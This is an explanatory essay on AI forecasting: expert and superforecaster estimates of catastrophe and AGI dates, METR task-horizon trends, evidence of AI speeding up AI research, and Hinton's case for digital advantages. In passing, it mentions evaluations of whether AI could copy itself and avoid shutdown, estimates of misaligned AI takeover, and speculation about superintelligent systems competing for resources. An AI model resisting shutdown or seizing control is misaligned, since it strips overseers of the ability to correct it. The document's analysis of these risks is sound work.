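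The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for nuclear war and disease. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from people's general sense of how dangerous the world is, rather than from what they know about AI.

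The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is mild evidence for the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, but nobody has shown that for events this rare.

In September 2025 the Institute published its first accuracy results, for short-range questions that had been resolved by then. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more. Both had thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. Superforecasters had also given the lower estimates of risk. The Institute's next project suggests that disagreement about progress explains only a small part of the disagreement about risk, so the superforecasters' larger errors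 on progress are not strong evidence that their risk estimates are too low.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Institute asked 22 people with strongly opposed views to work out together why they disagreed. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, whom the team found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

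At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't why they changed their forecasts. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause of the disagreement.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. There is a mathematical reason not to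 expect much more. If q is the chance that the answer is yes, a consistent forecaster's estimate today must satisfy

estimate now = q × (estimate after a yes) + (1 − q) × (estimate after a no)

A worried forecaster who puts the risk at 20% might move to 24% if a question resolves yes and to 16% if it resolves no, with each outcome equally likely. Forecasters can't expect to move towards their opponents on average, because if they did, they should already have moved.

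The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

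The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being. Many of the sceptics also considered their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high. They did not dismiss AI risk, but they put most of it centuries away.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*,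 describes a similar pattern among people with opposed views of AI's long-term future. They largely agree about the next few years, expecting AI to nearly max out existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine work.

After weeks of study and debate, the medians of the sceptics and the concerned group still differed by a factor of more than 100. Both groups were well informed, so it is hard to treat either median as an expert finding that the other side has overlooked.

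### The current expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it puts many of the same questions to members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round of questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

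The definition behind those dates is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. The dates are also for when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it appears.

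The 2050 date also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5). For the overall probability to reach 50%, the probability conditional on AGI arriving this century must reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Experts' conditional dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for 75%, so this would happen around 2057. This date is only approximate, because the medians come from separate answers, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates their confidence.

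These forecasts conflict less with Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years than they seem to, because his "superhuman" AI need not surpass people at everything. A system that excelled at hacking, research and persuasion but was a poor architect would meet his definition but not the panel's. The experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. That date is within Bengio's range, even though the panel's definition is harder to meet.

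### Earlier dates and easier definitions

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and build up a record, give much earlier dates. In July 2026, their dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both forecasts are about when one system will pass a list of tests, not about jobs. The weaker version requires tests such as exams, conversation and a video game, and the stronger version adds a physical task, assembling a model car.

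People who work on AI safety also expect AGI sooner than the panel does. At the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from that community answered a survey and agreed to have their answers published. Half of the years they gave for a 50% chance of AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a similar date, 2034, for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

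The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The project's forecasts for superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) have extremely wide ranges.

| Forecasters | What they are forecasting | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
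| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A list of tests, without a physical task | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including a physical task | October 2032 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AGI, with a lower bar than every task | Half of the 50% dates between about 2032 and 2037 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
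| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures, January 2026 | Superintelligence | 10% by 2027, 90% by 2195 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures, January 2026 | Superintelligence | 10% by 2028, 90% by 2165 |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Passing a list of tests is easier than outperforming the best accountants, lawyers and engineers at a reasonable price, so Metaculus and the panel could both be right. Definitions don't explain the whole gap, though. Alexander's AGI also has to do most knowledge work, yet his 50% date is 16 years earlier than the panel's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and human researchers checked, notes that people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

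The close agreement among safety leaders is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read much of the same work and because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. The narrow range of their central estimates also doesn't show how sure each person is. Kokotajlo, for example, is famous for short timelines, but the dates by which he saw a 10% and a 90% chance of AGI are 168 years apart.

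### Where forecasts have missed

In the spring round, the Institute asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was about an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by most of the amount that experts expected over eight months, and had passed the public's forecast.

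This result fits the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. But one model on one benchmark can't show that the panel is too cautious about AGI, since doing software tasks is much easier than doing every office job. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, while here they expect slightly faster progress. They expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

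Forecasters have also raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. The panel uses a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The change was modest considering how much AI had improved in those nine months, and most people moved by less than one point.

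Forecasts have erred in both directions. In January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his dates later. Still, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. That shared direction is more credible than any single date, although people who follow the same news may all react to it in the same way.

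### What the panel says about catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

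Forecasts for the death of more than a tenth of humanity are far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In a slow-progress scenario, where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid-progress scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

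Rapid progress therefore multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a huge one. In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow world.

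These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The threshold for a catastrophe was almost the same, and AI has since improved faster than those experts expected. The most likely explanation is that the two groups are made up of different people, since the tournament recruited heavily from effective altruism. Anyone quoting an "expert" probability of disaster should therefore say which experts gave it.

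Not all superforecasters give low numbers. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, according to a reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The tournament's 2% was for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, which a takeover need not do, so part of the difference could come from the question. But forecasters with good records on ordinary questions still disagree about this one.

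In September the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts by AI systems. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a website on which several leading models search for evidence every week and estimate the chances of various disasters. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the models estimate the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates are compatible with the panel's view but may not be independent of it, because the models can read what human forecasters have written.

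AI systems now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. AIRO also asks conditional questions, such as how risk would change if AI improved faster. A government would most like answers to these questions, but there is much less reason to trust the models on them.

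### Whether forecasts of extinction contain any information

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI, regardless of their source. They made this case in a July 2024 essay, which they reposted in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger's warning had attracted wide attention. They argue that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their guesses better than anyone else's.

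An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of past crashes, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they know how often asteroids of different sizes hit, and they have observed thousands of small ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trusting that judgement because of a good record in other areas, since excellence at predicting elections doesn't show any skill at predicting AI takeovers.

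Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring can't catch people who exaggerate tiny risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to have a 95% chance of ranking the honest one first.

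The figure of a trillion forecasts depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, because luck in which questions each one gets then matters far more than the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of that luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts should be enough. That is still far more than any panel asks for, so superforecasters' success in geopolitics is little help in deciding whether the chance of extinction is 1% or one in a million.

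Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible for the tournament's experts, but it explains less about its superforecasters, few of whom had any link to effective altruism. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, which can be checked against the record. That doesn't show whether they also underestimate the risk of extinction, but it is a reason not to assume they exaggerate everything about AI.

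In the new preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) limit their objection to the use of extinction probabilities in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They think numerical forecasts are usually good and don't accuse forecasters of wanting to mislead anyone. Narayanan even advises the Institute's expert panel.

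Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus at the time but was giving her own opinion, replied to the original essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that probabilities show who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they can complement tools such as scenario planning. Her first point is strong for questions about the next few years, since scored forecasts revealed how badly people had underestimated AI. For extinction, it depends on whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that good data on this doesn't exist and that Metaculus forecasts become less accurate as the time span grows.

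Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, offers a better defence in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He compares risk forecasts to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have tracked since the 1960s. Even if the estimates are too high or too low, repeated surveys show how beliefs change over time and how people expect a policy to affect the outcome. If the same experts doubled their estimate on the same question in a year, it would be worth finding out why.

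Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but argued that this also weakens the case against restrictions on AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse.

The forecasts are most useful where they depend least on the exact level of risk. For example, the panel claimed that rapid progress makes catastrophe several times more likely. People with very different estimates gave the same reason for this, and others can examine that reason. The panel's forecasts of smaller disasters are also useful, because we will see whether they were right. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones, as we do with asteroids. This would work if both had the same causes.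 We would learn a lot about careless engineering from a software error that shut down a power grid, but very little about whether a much more capable system would try to escape human control.

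## What measured progress says about timing

The forecasts above rest partly on measurements of what AI systems can already do. The best known is METR's time horizon. Measurements are less affected than surveys by people's moods and by how questions are worded. But they depend on which tasks the testers choose, and someone still has to decide how far to extend a trend to get a date from it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

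METR first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

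For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time t that a person needs, and one way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which happens when b log₂ t equals a, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is always shorter, by 1.39/b doublings. The early version of Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

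A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend so far

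| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
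| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five values come from a table METR (2026) published in January. They are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for Mythos come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

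The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On its older set of tasks, the doubling time had been 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Much of the apparent speed-up between the two sets of estimates therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

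*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with the fastest rate. Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the 89-day rate includes progress through this easier range. But recent models have kept up a similar pace on longer tasks. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16 hours for Mythos in a little over a year, which is four doublings, or one every three and a half months.

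The numbers become much less reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable. In 2023 GPT-4 could manage little beyond tasks of a few minutes. Three years later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", even though METR had doubled the number of long tasks a month earlier. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that is slightly too good for it from one that is far too good, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66.

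METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

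### Extending the trend by a month

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from Mythos's 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. If the standard is 80% success, going from 3.1 hours to 167 takes about 5.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50% success | From 3.1 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 23 months |
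| 7 months | 24 months | 40 months |

If we count from May 2026, when METR published the Mythos result, AI would complete half of the month-long tasks between March 2027 and May 2028, and 80% of them between October 2027 and September 2029. The second range assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, which they have roughly done so far. The November figures suggest that the earlier dates are more likely. Going from a 40-hour week to a month takes about two doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would reach the 50% milestone about seven months after Astra's release in September, in spring 2027.

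The starting figure of 16 hours could easily be wrong. It is a lower bound, and the interval around it runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the result would come almost four months later if we started from 8.5 hours and about seven months earlier if we started from 55.

Progress might also slow down. Part of the recent speed may come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Companies can increase the computing power they use for it very quickly while it is a small share of their total. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase, which it can't repeat. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's total, which depends on chips, electricity and money.

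On the other hand, cautious extensions of the trend already look too low. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. By early March it was about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a project, and have results that a program can check. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, since someone who already knows a project would often finish sooner. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer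 use, and found similar exponential trends but at very different absolute levels.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore a few hours at most, while the best models' horizon on METR's tasks is about a week. Some of the difference arises because OpenAI's staff are more familiar with their projects than METR's contractors are with their tasks.

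In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looks at 80% success and finds an even wider gap. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Experts may work up to ten times faster than the people METR times, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

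OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This fits Naam's finding if agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally is improving faster than their reliability. The kinds of task may also have changed, since staff decide what to give the agents.

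Agents' success depends on the type of work as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is much easier to reward a working program than a wise choice of research question.

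### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can keep rising when one test becomes too easy, because harder tests still separate the best models. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

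Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points a year, every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's recent rates and much faster than a doubling every seven months. The agreement is only partly independent, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR tested.

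The index also shares METR's bias towards work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

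### AI that speeds up AI research

The extrapolation above assumes a constant doubling time. If AI helps build better AI, each doubling could come sooner than the last. But research may also get harder as people use up the easy ideas, which would make each doubling take longer. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 3.4 doublings to a month-long horizon then take 12 months instead of almost 14. If each takes 10% longer, they take about 15. Feedback makes little difference over such a short period but much more over a longer one, because with a 10% reduction each time, the total can never exceed 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, however many doublings it includes. Shortages of chips, power or data would prevent unlimited improvement, but the calculation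 shows how people who agree about next year can disagree by decades about what follows.

METR looked for this feedback in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

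Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

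METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of research has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace is really only 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. An increase to 1.8 times would be a drastic change in how research works, while an increase to 1.3 times would be hard to distinguish from the effect of hiring good people.

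METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. These findings may be compatible, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

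Reports from staff are even harder to interpret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considers this very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. That shows they value the agents, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's activity figures don't by themselves establish faster scientific progress.

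The biggest problem with METR's assessment is that outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. Critics also point out that METR depends on Anthropic for access. But METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect the team's expectations.

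METR adds that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and isn't confident. Overall, the evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it is too weak to show that the whole field has sped up as much or that the feedback will strengthen.

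### From a trend to an arrival date

METR's assessment alarmed many people who work on AI safety. In January, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts to later dates, but he now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

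The extrapolation is naive because the measurements don't include a point at which AI becomes superhuman. Nobody knows how long the software horizon would have to be to meet Bengio's definition, and the expert panel's AGI would also have to outperform top professionals in law, teaching and management. AI could complete month-long programming tasks in 2027 and still choose research projects badly. But the horizon has grown more than 200-fold in about three years, which makes it harder to argue that Bengio's earliest dates are absurd.

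Fast progress also doesn't show that a system will cause harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

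## Advantages of digital systems over brains

We can't tell from AI's fast progress so far whether it will level off near human ability. As his second reason for concern, Bengio argues that digital computers have advantages over brains because of how they work, so an AI that only matched people's reasoning could still learn and do far more than any person. Geoffrey Hinton set out the argument in his May 2023 lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence", and his summary is in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

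### Hinton's argument

A digital program runs the same way on any suitable machine. A copy of a neural network's weights therefore works just as well on a second machine, and it preserves the network's knowledge if the first machine is destroyed. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls such a model "immortal" for this reason.

Copies can also share out their learning. A company runs the same model on, say, a thousand machines and gives each copy different data. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to do better on that data. The copies then exchange these changes, and all of them apply the average. If w stands for the weights they started with, and Δ₁ to Δ_N for the changes that N copies calculated, the new weights are

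w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Every copy then has the same weights again, and those weights reflect all the data, although each copy saw only a thousandth of it. In a talk that Stellar Moments summarised in January 2026, Hinton compared this to a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing what every course taught.

AI companies already train large models in roughly this way, but the method has limits. The copies must start from the same weights and average often, because networks that have drifted apart store their knowledge in incompatible ways. Averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. If only one copy in a thousand encounters a fact, the resulting change is divided by a thousand, so the model may need to see the fact many times. Beyond a certain number, extra copies mostly duplicate the others' changes and speed up learning very little.

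A brain stores what it has learned in the connections between its cells. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. A pupil therefore has to watch and listen to a teacher and practise until they can do something similar, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

Hinton also thinks computers have a better learning method, backpropagation. It starts from an error in a network's output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This requires an exact description of every step that produced the output, which a digital computer can supply. Hinton says no method for analog hardware scales nearly as well, and concludes that digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge.

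In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that GPT-4 was already thousands of times more knowledgeable than a person, according to the University of Oxford's *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*. This is plausible if knowledge means the number of facts a system can recall. But the models that failed Epoch AI's office tasks could recall more facts than any of its staff, so recalling more facts is not enough to do a job better.

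Hinton's predictions about what digital minds would want are less well supported. In his written summary, he says they should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and didn't evolve. But Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, writes that in the Romanes Lecture Hinton expected superintelligent systems to compete for resources until the most aggressive ones prevailed. Such competition would itself be a kind of evolution. The ability to copy weights is compatible with either outcome.

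### Mortal computation

Digital chips allow exact copying, but they need more electricity and more precise manufacturing than analog chips. Each transistor in a digital chip must settle clearly into "on" or "off", and a single multiplication takes many transistors. An analog chip can multiply with much less energy. If a voltage represents a neuron's activity and a component's conductance represents a weight, the current through the component is their product. Currents that meet in a wire then add up automatically.

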